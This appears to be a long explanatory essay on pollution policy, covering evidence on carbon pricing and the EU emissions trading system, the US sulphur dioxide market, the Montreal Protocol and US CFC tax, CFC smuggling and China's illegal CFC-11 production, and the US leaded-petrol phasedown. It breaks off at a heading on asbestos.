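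The percentages also differ in which emissions they are measured against. Green reports a study in which the European Union's trading system cut emissions at the plants it covered by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012. Those plants produced about 45 percent of the EU's emissions, so the cut equaled about 4.5 percent of the total. The reviews also focused on different parts of the world. Seventy percent of Green's studies were about Europe, while 35 of the 80 papers in the later review were about China's pilot trading schemes, where the average cut was 13.1 percent.

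The later review is the better guide to the size of the effect, since it drew on a wider search, weighted the estimates and corrected for publication bias. But Green also asked whether carbon pricing is enough, and the answer is much the same whichever review is right. By one calculation Green cites, an average G20 country would have to cut emissions by 11.3 percent every year to limit warming to 1.5°C. A one-off cut of seven or ten percent is useful but falls far short of that.

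### The European Union's trading system

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and covers power stations, heavy industry, airlines and, more recently, ships. In its first years, governments largely set their own caps and gave most permits away. According to Green, one study found that the combined caps were only 0.45 percent below what firms would have emitted anyway. In April 2006, the first audited figures showed that firms had more permits than they needed, and the price of a permit fell from about €30 to half that within days. The permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007 because firms couldn't save them for the next trading period. Four of the studies in Green's review found no discernible effect in this period, though it was officially a pilot and probably isn't a fair test.

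The second period had a tighter cap, but the financial crisis cut industrial output, and firms could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 there were about two billion spare permits, more than a year's worth of emissions, and a permit cost around €5. Emissions stayed under the cap, as the law required, but they would have done so with very little effort from firms. A fixed tax of €20 would at least have kept some pressure on firms during the recession, and so would a price floor like the one Roberts and Spence proposed in 1976.

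The EU repaired the system by delaying auctions and then, from 2019, running a Market Stability Reserve, which holds back permits when the surplus is large and releases them when it is small. The reserve and a faster-falling cap helped raise the permit price from less than €10 in 2017 to a peak of just over €100 in early 2023.

In November 2026, the European Commission reported in its *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026) that emissions covered by the EU's emissions trading system fell two percent in 2025, and that permit auctions raised €43.2 billion that year. Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026) credits the system with halving emissions in the sectors it covers since 2005.

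Emissions did halve, but a lot of the fall had causes other than the trading system. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues' average for the EU is a cut of 7.3 percent, though most of that evidence comes from years when permits were cheap, so the system's contribution is probably larger by now. In 2024 emissions from power stations dropped by 12 percent, which ESG Post's *EU carbon emissions fall 5% in 2024, 50% since 2005* attributes to more renewable and nuclear electricity and less coal and gas. The carbon price helps renewables compete, but governments also subsidised wind and solar power for two decades, and nuclear plants returning from repairs would have restarted anyway. In 2025 emissions from heavy industry fell by 2.5 percent, and The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises* (2026) links part of this to weaker construction, which lowers emissions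 by reducing demand for materials such as steel, without making their production cleaner.

### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

An earlier American programme is a big reason for economists' enthusiasm about permit markets. Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and forms fine particles that damage people's lungs. In 1990 Congress decided to cut power stations' emissions to about half their 1980 level. The EPA gave plants free permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. The scheme covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and nearly all fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Plants could sell spare permits or save them. They had to measure their emissions continuously, and the fine for a ton without a permit was $2,000, usually many times what a permit cost, so almost everyone complied.

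Emissions fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to about five million in 2010, well below the final cap of just under nine million. The cuts were also much cheaper than expected. Forecasters had talked of permit prices of several hundred dollars, but in 1996 a permit cost less than $100.

It is less clear how much of the saving came from trading. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, found that better technology and cheaper low-sulphur coal had more than halved the cost of cutting another ton at plants that switched to that coal. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal east from Wyoming. Carlson and colleagues estimated that trading could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform limit on emission rates, but plants missed most of the possible gains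 in the first two years. The freedom to choose how to comply mattered more. Plants could have used the cheap coal under a limit on emission rates, even without a market, but not under a rule that made every plant install a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from the exhaust.

Similar caution applies to other estimates of what permit markets save. *Experience with Market-Based Environmental Policy Instruments* (Stavins 2001) cites a survey of eight studies of air pollution in which conventional rules cost between 1.07 and 22 times as much as the cheapest possible approach. Stavins warns against making too much of this, because the survey compared real rules with an ideal market, and real markets have not always performed as expected.

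A court ruling ended the sulphur market. By 2005 scientists had learned that fine particles did more damage than Congress had assumed, which meant the cap was too loose. The EPA couldn't change the cap itself, so it issued a rule that would have made plants in eastern states hand over two permits for each ton from 2010, and the price of a permit passed $1,000 in 2005. In July 2008 a federal appeals court struck the rule down, holding that the EPA had no authority to change what the permits were worth, and that regional trading didn't ensure that each state stopped polluting the states downwind of it. The second objection is the problem in the example of the two lakes.

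The court later let the rule stand until the EPA could replace it. The replacement, issued in 2011, gave each state its own limit, restricted trade between states and didn't accept the old permits. At the EPA's 2012 auction, an old permit sold for less than a dollar. Emissions kept falling because of the newer rules and cheap natural gas, rather than the original market. That market had worked well for about a decade but then couldn't adapt, because Congress never passed the law needed to tighten it.

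### Which policies came before large falls in emissions?

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) started with emissions and worked back to policies, whereas most evaluations pick a policy and measure its effect. It searched for sudden, large falls in emissions in 41 countries between 2000 and 2020, after allowing for economic growth, population and weather. It then checked which policies the government had introduced or tightened within about two years of each fall. The study covered about 1,500 policies but found only 69 large falls, 63 of which it could match to at least one policy. The average fall was 19 percent.

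Some of the other policies may also have worked. The method can only detect falls in emissions above a minimum size, which varies between 4.5 and 13 percent, so it would often miss a carbon price with the average effect found in the pooled studies. It would also miss a policy that worked slowly.

Seventy percent of the falls in emissions that were matched to policies followed two or more policies, and most kinds of policy preceded bigger falls when governments combined them with others. For example, bans and phase-outs of fossil-fuel heating preceded falls of about 32 percent alongside other policies but about 13 percent alone. The exception was taxation, in which Stechemesser and colleagues include permit markets. It was about as effective alone as in combination, especially in industries run by profit-seeking firms. In the electricity sector, every successful mix included some form of pricing.

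There are good reasons why combining a tax with a ban or standard might work. If a government bans new gas boilers, people can keep using their old ones for 20 years, and some will repair a boiler they would otherwise have replaced. A fuel tax gives them a reason to turn the old boiler down now and replace it sooner. When a standard makes cars more efficient, driving gets cheaper and people do more of it, unless a tax offsets the savings.

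INET Oxford's *Background*, a summary of the study from one of the institutes involved, states that bans on coal plants and combustion-engine cars don't bring major reductions on their own. This result is weaker than it sounds, because many of those bans had deadlines that were still years away when the data ended in 2020. The study therefore mostly tested the effect of announcing a ban and provides little evidence about bans in force. The sample is also small, with only ten large falls in electricity-sector emissions across all 41 countries, and Stechemesser and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether one policy in a mix caused most of the fall.

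British coal power is probably the best case for combining incentives with bans. From 2013 the government charged power stations a top-up on the EU permit price. Green cites a study which found that this cut the power sector's emissions by 41 to 49 percent over four years, far more than most carbon prices have achieved. But Britain was also tightening air pollution standards and subsidising renewables, and in 2015 it announced that coal power would have to end. The last coal plant closed in September 2024. The carbon price had driven out most coal power long before the deadline, but the deadline gave investors reason to expect that it would not return.

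Britain had an unusual advantage because it already had plenty of gas-fired plants that could run for more hours. It was still in the EU trading system, so when its coal plants needed fewer permits, firms in other countries could use the spare permits. The cut in Europe's total emissions was therefore smaller than the cut in Britain's, though the Market Stability Reserve later absorbed part of the surplus.

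Firms facing a carbon price have usually switched fuels or become more efficient and continued the activity. The United States taxed ozone-depleting chemicals and let refiners trade lead credits while phasing out those chemicals and leaded gasoline, but legal limits set the end point. Partial cuts in carbon dioxide emissions are still very valuable, because the harm builds up gradually and depends on the total in the atmosphere. A scheme that removes seven percent of emissions prevents very roughly seven percent of the damage they would have done. If the harm occurred only above a threshold, the same cut might prevent none of it.

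### Were the prices simply too low?

Supporters of carbon pricing can reply that governments have hardly tried it. Green quotes a survey of experts who put the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at $80 to $300. In 2020, half of the world's carbon prices were below $10 a ton, and the average across all emissions, including unpriced ones, was about $2. On this view, the modest results reflect token prices and are weak evidence of what a proper Pigouvian tax would achieve.

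If price were the main thing holding these schemes back, the expensive ones should have achieved more. They didn't, going by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues' averages before the correction for publication bias:

| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Estimated cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US power plants | $3 | 21% |
| Chinese pilot schemes | under $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |
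| EU Emissions Trading System | $20 | 7.3% |

But this is a poor test, because the places differ in many other ways. China had many cheap ways to cut emissions. The American scheme started just as shale drilling made gas cheap, so a small charge on coal may have been enough to prompt a switch to gas. In the pooled data, 91 percent of the variation in prices is between schemes rather than within them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a higher price from the effect of other differences between countries.

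Changes within a single place are more informative, and they support the objection. Emissions fell further when Sweden and the UK raised their carbon prices, and the EU system became more effective as it became stricter. The OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) also lists low prices as one reason pricing hasn't consistently cut power-sector emissions in developing countries. So higher prices would very likely have achieved more.

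In the long run, a one percent rise in the price of a fuel reduces its use by between 0.31 and 0.85 percent, according to the studies that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling the price would cut fuel use by between 19 and 45 percent. To cut it by 90 percent, the price would have to rise about fifteenfold even on the most favourable estimate. The fifteenfold figure is not a realistic forecast, because people switch completely once a good substitute becomes cheaper, as British power companies did. Where there is no good substitute, a price that reflects the harm could still leave much of the activity going on, which is how a Pigouvian tax is meant to work.

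There is little direct evidence about the effects of high carbon prices. Fewer than ten studies cover schemes that averaged more than $30 a tonne, and *Carbon pricing works*, a statement from the Potsdam climate institute about the pooled review, notes that the review doesn't take account of the recent rise in prices. Sweden had the world's highest carbon price in 2020, at $119 a tonne, and estimates of how much it reduced emissions range from nothing to 17 percent a year. Green calls the top figure an outlier.

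The objection also depends on governments having been able to charge more. Australia repealed its carbon price after two years. Voters in Washington state rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018, after heavy spending by the fossil fuel industry. South Africa got its tax passed by exempting 60 to 95 percent of firms' emissions at first. British Columbia, long a favourite example among economists, scrapped its consumer carbon tax in April 2025. The EU has kept its system for two decades and made it much stricter, so governments can sustain a serious price, but pressure to weaken it continues. In July 2026 the EU proposed letting companies keep free permits for longer and use international credits from 2036, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported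 on a leaked compromise meant to shield industry from rising carbon costs.

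## Why did the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals succeed, and where was it evaded?

Carbon prices have mostly reduced activities that governments were willing to let continue. Governments went much further with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In a 1987 treaty, they agreed to halve the use of the main ones, and by 1996 the rich countries had stopped nearly all production. Rooper (2024) reports in *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees* that by 2009 the treaty's members had phased out 98 percent of the pollutants it covers.

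The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). They don't burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. Their stability also makes them dangerous, because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom isn't used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so it goes on to destroy many more. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs can last for a century, so releasing them in any country does lasting harm worldwide.

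In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could deplete the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, a loss soon known as the ozone hole.

### The parts of the treaty

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It limited five CFCs and three halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers). Under the original terms, set out in *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle 1989), each rich country had to hold its production and consumption of CFCs to the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them by 20 percent from July 1993 and by 50 percent from July 1998. The protocol required only a freeze on halons, starting in 1992. The negotiators chose 1986 as the baseline so that no country could gain by raising its output during the talks.

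The Montreal Protocol limited each group of chemicals as a whole, weighting each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. A kilogram of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 kilograms of CFC-11. A country could therefore cut either 100 tonnes of CFC-113 or 80 tonnes of CFC-11, whichever its industry could more easily do without. This gave countries some of the flexibility of a permit market.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years (Americans used 0.84 kilograms per person in 1985). The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop buying non-members' products that contained them. The CFCs in a refrigerator are worth very little compared with the refrigerator, but a country that stayed out risked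 losing the sale of the whole refrigerator. Nangle expected this to be a strong reason to join for exporters such as South Korea and Mexico, and a weak one for the poorest countries, which exported few such goods.

Funding helped poorer countries take part in the phase-out. At a 1990 meeting in London, the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals and has received more than $4 billion from richer ones. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes how the fund checked its spending. At its third meeting, the executive committee rejected every work programme the agencies had submitted because the plans were confusing and overlapped. Much of the money went on equipment and expertise from companies in rich countries, which gave those companies a reason to support the treaty.

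The treaty also made it unusually easy to tighten the limits. Two-thirds of the members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Since the London changes, the two-thirds must include a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

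Members soon used both powers. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest CFC producer, promised to stop making the chemicals. In 1990 members replaced the halving agreed in 1987 with a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they moved the phase-out date forward by four years.

| Meeting | CFC limit for rich countries | Other changes |
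|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut by 1998 | Freeze on halons |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Multilateral Fund; more CFCs and two solvents added |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 | HCFCs (milder substitutes for CFCs) and the pesticide methyl bromide added |
| Montreal, 1997 | No change | Licences for imports and exports |
| Kigali, 2016 | No change | HFCs (substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate) added |

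Developing countries followed with a freeze on CFCs in 1999, a 50 percent cut in 2005, an 85 percent cut in 2007 and a complete phase-out in 2010.

Even after these dates, a country can make a banned chemical for a use that the members agree is essential. Under the test they adopted in 1992, a use is essential if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no workable alternative exists. Asthma inhalers met this test for many years. DeSombre reports that members turned down a number of other applications. They have been more lenient with methyl bromide, which farmers use to fumigate soil. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) notes that farmers frequently received exemptions after the deadline.

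The Montreal Protocol restricts production and trade but not use, so anyone with an old refrigerator could keep it running on stockpiled or recycled CFCs. This made the phase-out cheaper and easier to accept, but it also let smugglers pass off illegal CFCs as legal ones.

### The state of the ozone layer

Lundberg and colleagues report that countries were on average below their limits for most of the schedule, and that developing countries tended to start cutting before they had to. The ozone layer itself recovers much more slowly, because the CFCs already in the air take decades to break down. A hole still opens over Antarctica every spring. Rooper gives 2040 as the projected date for a return to 1980 ozone levels, which is the 2022 international scientific assessment's projection for most of the world. The assessment expected the Arctic to take until about 2045 and the Antarctic until about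 2066.

### Why the negotiators chose limits

Governments had already tried banning one use of CFCs. The United States prohibited most CFC spray cans from 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway imposed similar bans. World production of the two main CFCs fell from its 1974 peak of over 700 million kilograms, but other uses kept growing, and by 1986 production had nearly returned to that peak.

A year before the Montreal Protocol, the United Nations Environment Programme held a workshop on alternative ways to regulate ozone-depleting chemicals. *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies* (Ambler, 1986), a paper from the British trade department, compared five options: a cap on production capacity, a limit on total consumption, a tax, bans on particular uses, and rules requiring particular equipment.

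Ambler expected bans on particular uses to be wasteful as well as leaky. Suppose the aim is to cut 100 tonnes across two industries, and in both the cost of cutting each further tonne rises from zero along the same straight line. Taking all 100 tonnes from one industry then costs twice as much as taking 50 from each. A cap or a tax avoids the extra cost by spreading the cuts, as with the two factories.

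In theory the best policy was a tax equal to the harm, but Ambler judged this unworkable because nobody knew how much damage a kilogram of CFCs did to the ozone layer, let alone what that damage cost. An appendix compares a flat tax with a fixed quantity when demand is uncertain and reaches Weitzman's conclusion that the better choice depends on the slopes of the marginal cost and benefit curves. Ambler suggested that governments treat regulation as a precaution against serious damage, in which case a cap on capacity or total use looked best.

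This was sound economics, but it also suited Britain. The European Community was arguing for a cap on production capacity, and European producers had so much spare capacity that they could have met one for years without cutting output. The treaty instead limited production and consumption, which was much stricter.

### How the United States combined a ban with a price

The treaty left each government to decide how to stay within its limits. The EPA considered auctioning permits, giving quotas to producers and importers, charging fees, controlling particular uses, and combining quotas with controls. According to Nangle, it chose quotas because users might pay a fee and keep using the chemicals, so fees couldn't guarantee that the country would meet its limit. Fees and auctions might also have been illegal, because it was unclear whether the EPA could raise more money than the programme cost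 to run.

The EPA gave the quotas, called allowances, to producers and importers based on their business in 1986. There were only five American producers and about ten importers, so the EPA had few firms to watch. The many businesses that used CFCs needed no permit. The EPA left trading out of its first rule in 1988, but Congress allowed it in the Clean Air Act of 1990, provided that each trade slightly reduced the total.

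The one drawback the EPA saw was that free allowances would make the producers richer. A cap makes a chemical scarce and raises its price, and whoever holds the allowances keeps the increase. Congress dealt with this by taxing the chemicals from January 1990. The tax started at $1.37 a pound for CFC-11, about twice the price of the product according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), and varied with how much ozone each chemical destroys. The law originally set a rate of $2.65 for 1993, but Congress raised it. The later figures here come from two Internal Revenue Service articles by Boroshok, *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* and *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*.

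| Year | Base tax per pound | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580 million |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757 million |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $612 million |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515 million |

Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *26 USC 4681*, the rate has risen by 45 cents a year since 1995, which makes it $19.30 in 2026.

Congress also closed some loopholes. Dealers who stocked up before a tax increase had to pay the difference on their stock each January. Importers paid tax on the CFCs that foreign goods contained or were made with. A dehumidifier was assigned a standard 0.344 pounds of CFC-12, so its tax in 1990 was 47 cents. But Congress taxed halons lightly. Halon-1301 destroys ten times as much ozone as CFC-11, so the normal formula would have given a tax of $33.50 a pound in 1993. The actual rate was about 25 cents. Halon-1301 was mainly used to put out fires in aircraft, military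 vehicles and oil platforms, where a good substitute was hard to find.

A tax on top of a cap reduces pollution further only if it raises the price above what buyers already pay under the cap. Suppose a CFC costs 70 cents a pound to make, and the cap makes it so scarce that buyers bid the price up to $2.50. With a tax of $1.37, buyers still pay $2.50 and use the same amount, but the government takes $1.37 of the $1.80 that the producers would have kept. If the tax rises to $3.35, the producers have to charge at least $4.05, so buyers want less than the cap allows and pollution falls.

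Supporters of the tax credit it with cuts well beyond those the treaty required. DeSombre mentions that some people give the tax more credit for the phase-out than they give the treaty's limits. The timing fits, because the amount of taxed chemicals that firms sold or used fell from 375 million pounds in 1993 to 135 million in 1995, and by the middle of the decade the tax had roughly tripled the price of many of them.

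However, American law was also stricter than the treaty, so beating the treaty's limits doesn't show that the tax was responsible. Boroshok attributes the faster cuts to the Clean Air Act and to the chemical industry's development of substitutes. Firms also knew that production would become illegal in 1996, so they had good reason to prepare. European taxes were lower, according to DeSombre, yet the European Community stopped producing CFCs for most uses a year before the United States did. The American tax probably made users switch sooner and certainly raised a lot of money, but a fast phase-out was possible without a tax that high.

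### Why the phase-out worked

We can't know how the phase-out would have gone without the trade restrictions or without DuPont, and Lundberg and colleagues point out that rigorous studies of the treaty's effects are scarce. The order of events and which uses were hardest to give up still provide some evidence.

Visible harm explains the later tightening better than it explains the original treaty. The ozone hole frightened people, but in September 1987 scientists hadn't yet established that CFCs caused it. A Clinton White House report on the environment describes "significant uncertainties" at the time of the talks. The negotiators were mostly acting on forecasts. The EPA, for example, expected about 154 million extra cases of the more common skin cancers in the United States by 2075 if nobody controlled CFCs, and fewer than four million if governments halved CFC production and froze halons.

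Forecasts like these made the treaty an excellent deal for the United States. The EPA estimated that the 1987 limits would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits over the following century and more, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had joined, Americans would have gained more than $1.3 trillion. These figures depend heavily on how one values lives saved in the distant future, but costs would have had to be more than 60 times higher to exceed the benefits of acting alone. Countries usually hesitate to cut pollution because others might not follow, but the United States, the largest economy, had little reason to wait.

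American companies also came to support an international agreement. They had already lost most of the spray can market and expected Congress to impose further restrictions, so they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. DuPont and the main industry group both backed an agreement before the treaty was signed.

DeSombre shows that the prospect of limits led companies to develop substitutes for CFCs, contrary to the common claim that the treaty was easy because substitutes already existed. DuPont had stopped looking for alternatives around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. That year the industry group said that fully satisfactory substitutes wouldn't be available in the foreseeable future. By 1988 DuPont and AT&T were announcing competitively priced substitutes for electronics and food packaging. Many others cost five to ten times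 as much as the CFCs they replaced, so no company would have developed them without knowing that customers would have to buy them.

The ban therefore created a market for substitutes, but it relied on chemistry that already existed. Researchers had identified promising compounds, all with some limitation, and it was unclear whether anyone would pay to fix the problems. If every candidate had been useless, the same deadline would have led to a long list of exemptions for essential uses. The phase-out was also easier because a few large chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs. Regulators could measure production at the factories, and the companies that lost CFC sales were well placed to sell the substitutes.

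The trade restrictions and the fund best explain why nearly everyone else joined. By September 1999 the treaty had 170 members, including many countries that had done little to cause the problem and had more urgent worries. Their effects are hard to separate because the restrictions and the fund were introduced at about the same time. But Lundberg and colleagues find that countries ratified amendments to the treaty faster after signing regional trade agreements, especially agreements with clauses about ozone. This suggests that governments cared about access to markets.

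The cost of substitutes fits the pattern of delays better than the other explanations do. Electronics firms and packaging makers switched quickly. Exemptions lasted longest for inhalers and soil fumigation, where alternatives were poor or slow to arrive. People broke the law mainly where switching was expensive.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

When American CFC production ended, about 90 million cars on the country's roads had air conditioners designed for CFC-12. Owners had converted only 5,000 of them, according to Boroshok. A conversion cost $200 to $800, so most people preferred to refill the old system. A garage that bought smuggled CFCs could do this cheaply and still make a large profit.

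Smugglers had a ready supply of CFCs, because developing countries could go on making them until 2010 and Russia missed its phase-out deadline. Evading the tax, which was about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder in 1995, made smuggling more profitable. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because recycled CFCs were legal to import and the label was very hard to disprove. Others declared that a shipment was only passing through the United States and then never sent it on.

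*How to Enforce a Carbon Tax* (Pasfield and Paeffgen, 2013) reports that in the mid-1990s CFCs were second only to cocaine among the illegal goods coming through the port of Miami. The EPA carefully checked the companies that had allowances, but it was largely unaware that companies without allowances were importing CFCs. Customs officers knew who was importing them but had never heard of the phase-out. Smugglers brought in hundreds of thousands of pounds of CFCs before the agencies shared what they knew.

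The total amount of smuggled CFCs is uncertain. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20 percent of the CFCs in use came from the black market. But the companies sold the substitutes that smugglers undercut, so they had a reason to choose a high figure. Big industrial users mostly avoided smuggled CFCs, which were often impure and could ruin expensive equipment. DeSombre therefore expected the trade to shrink as old cars were scrapped. It did shrink in the United States, helped by prosecutions and by the licences that members agreed on in 1997.

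A tax without a ban would also have led to smuggling, because smugglers profit from the gap between the legal price and the price abroad, whether a tax or a shortage caused it. But the exceptions to the ban removed its usual advantage in enforcement, since an inspector who found a cylinder of CFCs still had to show that it was new, untaxed or unlicensed.

### The unexpected CFC-11

Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. In May 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that someone was still producing it.

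Scientists detected new emissions of CFC-11 by measuring how much of it was in the air. The atmosphere held a little over five million tonnes, of which roughly two percent, or about 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, another 50,000 must have entered the air. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but those leaks should decline over time. After 2012, however, the fall in CFC-11 slowed by about half, and the scientists calculated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. Official reports had shown almost no production for years, but they don't include illegal production.

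To find the source, researchers used monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind had blown from certain places, and the researchers modelled the winds to estimate how much each region was releasing. In 2019 they traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions, 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has established where the rest came from, because large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect it.

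The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese companies that made insulating foam. Several admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and tightened its control of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level, and global emissions had also fallen sharply. The episode will probably delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most.

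The treaty's formal penalties played little part in this. Lundberg and colleagues explain that its procedures focus on helping countries comply, and that a country loses its rights under the treaty only in extreme cases. China never lost its rights. The outcome seems to have depended on outsiders being able to measure the violation, and on the Chinese government being both embarrassed by it and able to stop it. Illegal production had continued for about six years before anyone reported it, even though CFC-11 is easy to monitor because it has no natural source and stays in the air for decades.

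### Substitutes that warmed the climate

Many companies first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still destroy ozone, but much less of it. HCFC-22, for example, does about a twentieth as much damage per tonne as CFC-11. When the treaty began to phase out HCFCs too, companies moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do no damage to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, the most common one, warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

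Phasing out CFCs still helped the climate a great deal, because CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and a tonne of CFC-12 causes roughly eight times as much warming as a tonne of HFC-134a. But the world kept buying more refrigerators and air conditioners. Lundberg and colleagues find that countries used more HFCs as their limits on HCFCs tightened, and that new trade agreements strengthened the effect.

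Pricing alone wouldn't have prevented this. The American tax was based only on damage to ozone, so companies paid nothing on HFCs. A tax or a ban can push people towards a substitute that causes another harm, unless the rule covers that harm too.

In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs into the treaty. Rich countries have to cut them by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85 percent by the late 2040s. The cuts could avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Some uses still lack a good alternative, so the Kigali Amendment doesn't ban HFCs completely. Smugglers have already brought HFCs into the European Union to evade its quotas. In the United States, Congress ordered similar cuts in 2020, and the EPA again gave producers and importers allowances that they can trade.

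## What do leaded petrol, asbestos and alcohol show about when bans hold?

CFCs were fairly easy to ban because they had workable substitutes and only a few large makers. Bans on other products have had mixed results. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and hardly anyone noticed. It tried to ban asbestos in 1989 but lost in court two years later. It banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban almost 14 years later.

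### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. But the lead in exhaust fumes harms children's brains and raises adults' blood pressure. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, describe how the EPA got rid of it. New cars from the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which lead destroys, so they had to use unleaded petrol. The EPA also limited how much lead refineries could use:

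| From | Limit per gallon | Could refineries trade? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 grams, averaged over all petrol | No |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams, leaded petrol only | Yes |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams | Yes, and save credits for later |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams | Saved credits only |
| January 1988 | 0.1 grams | No |
| January 1996 | Zero | No |

(Large refineries had a looser limit in the first year, and small ones until 1983.)

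Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter under the 1.1-gram limit, so each may use 110 million grams of lead. If one averages 0.9 grams a gallon, it has 20 million grams to spare. The other can buy these and average 1.3 grams. Before 1985 the right to use a gram typically cost less than a cent, so the buyer would typically pay less than $200,000. A refinery that made more leaded petrol could use more lead, so the scheme, unlike cap-and-trade, didn't fix the total amount of lead used.

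Trading helped make the limits politically possible. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing them, and small refineries wanted relief because they lacked the equipment to raise octane without lead. But new evidence about lead's effects on health made relaxing the limits hard to defend, and some large refiners had already bought the equipment and didn't want their competitors to avoid the same cost. Trading let small refineries comply by buying credits that large ones could sell. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme, argues that the resulting agreement mattered more than the money saved.

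Nobody knows exactly how much money that was, because the EPA didn't collect full data on prices. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars, based on scattered reports of what credits cost. Refineries found trading useful, since the share of lead traded rose from about seven percent in 1983 to over 50 percent in 1987. Letting them save credits in 1985, before the limit fell, probably cut the cost of the 0.1-gram limit by at least $226 million, or about a fifth.

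The scheme was also easy to abuse. A service station that mixed alcohol into leaded petrol counted as a refinery, so by adding ten gallons of alcohol it gained the right to another 11 grams of lead, and could sell that right. About 600 of these blenders were soon reporting trades, compared with about 250 ordinary refineries, and their reports were full of mistakes. Some firms claimed credits for petrol they had never made, and a false credit could be resold several times before the EPA noticed. After the EPA began auditing firms, it proposed $54 million in penalties in 1987, three times the previous total.

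Most of the fall in lead came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded petrol, not from trading or the limits on refineries. Newell and Rogers report that the limits accounted for about 36 percent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The limits mainly made lead fall sooner. By 1981 it had reached a level that new cars alone wouldn't have achieved until about 1987.

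In 1985 the EPA calculated that banning lead in petrol from 1988 would cost refiners another $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million. It waited because some older engines seemed to need about 0.1 grams of lead per gallon to protect their valves. In 1990 Congress wrote a ban into the Clean Air Act, and by the time the ban took effect in 1996, almost all the lead had gone. The ban was still useful because the 0.1-gram limit would have let refiners go on selling leaded petrol indefinitely.

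Other countries took much longer. Algeria was the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, and stopped in July 2021. The cost of upgrading refineries explains only part of the delay. In 2010 Innospec, which made the lead additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts over bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia, some of them meant to keep those countries buying it. Small propeller planes still burn leaded fuel, because many of their engines need very high octane and substitutes have been slow to arrive.

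### Asbestos

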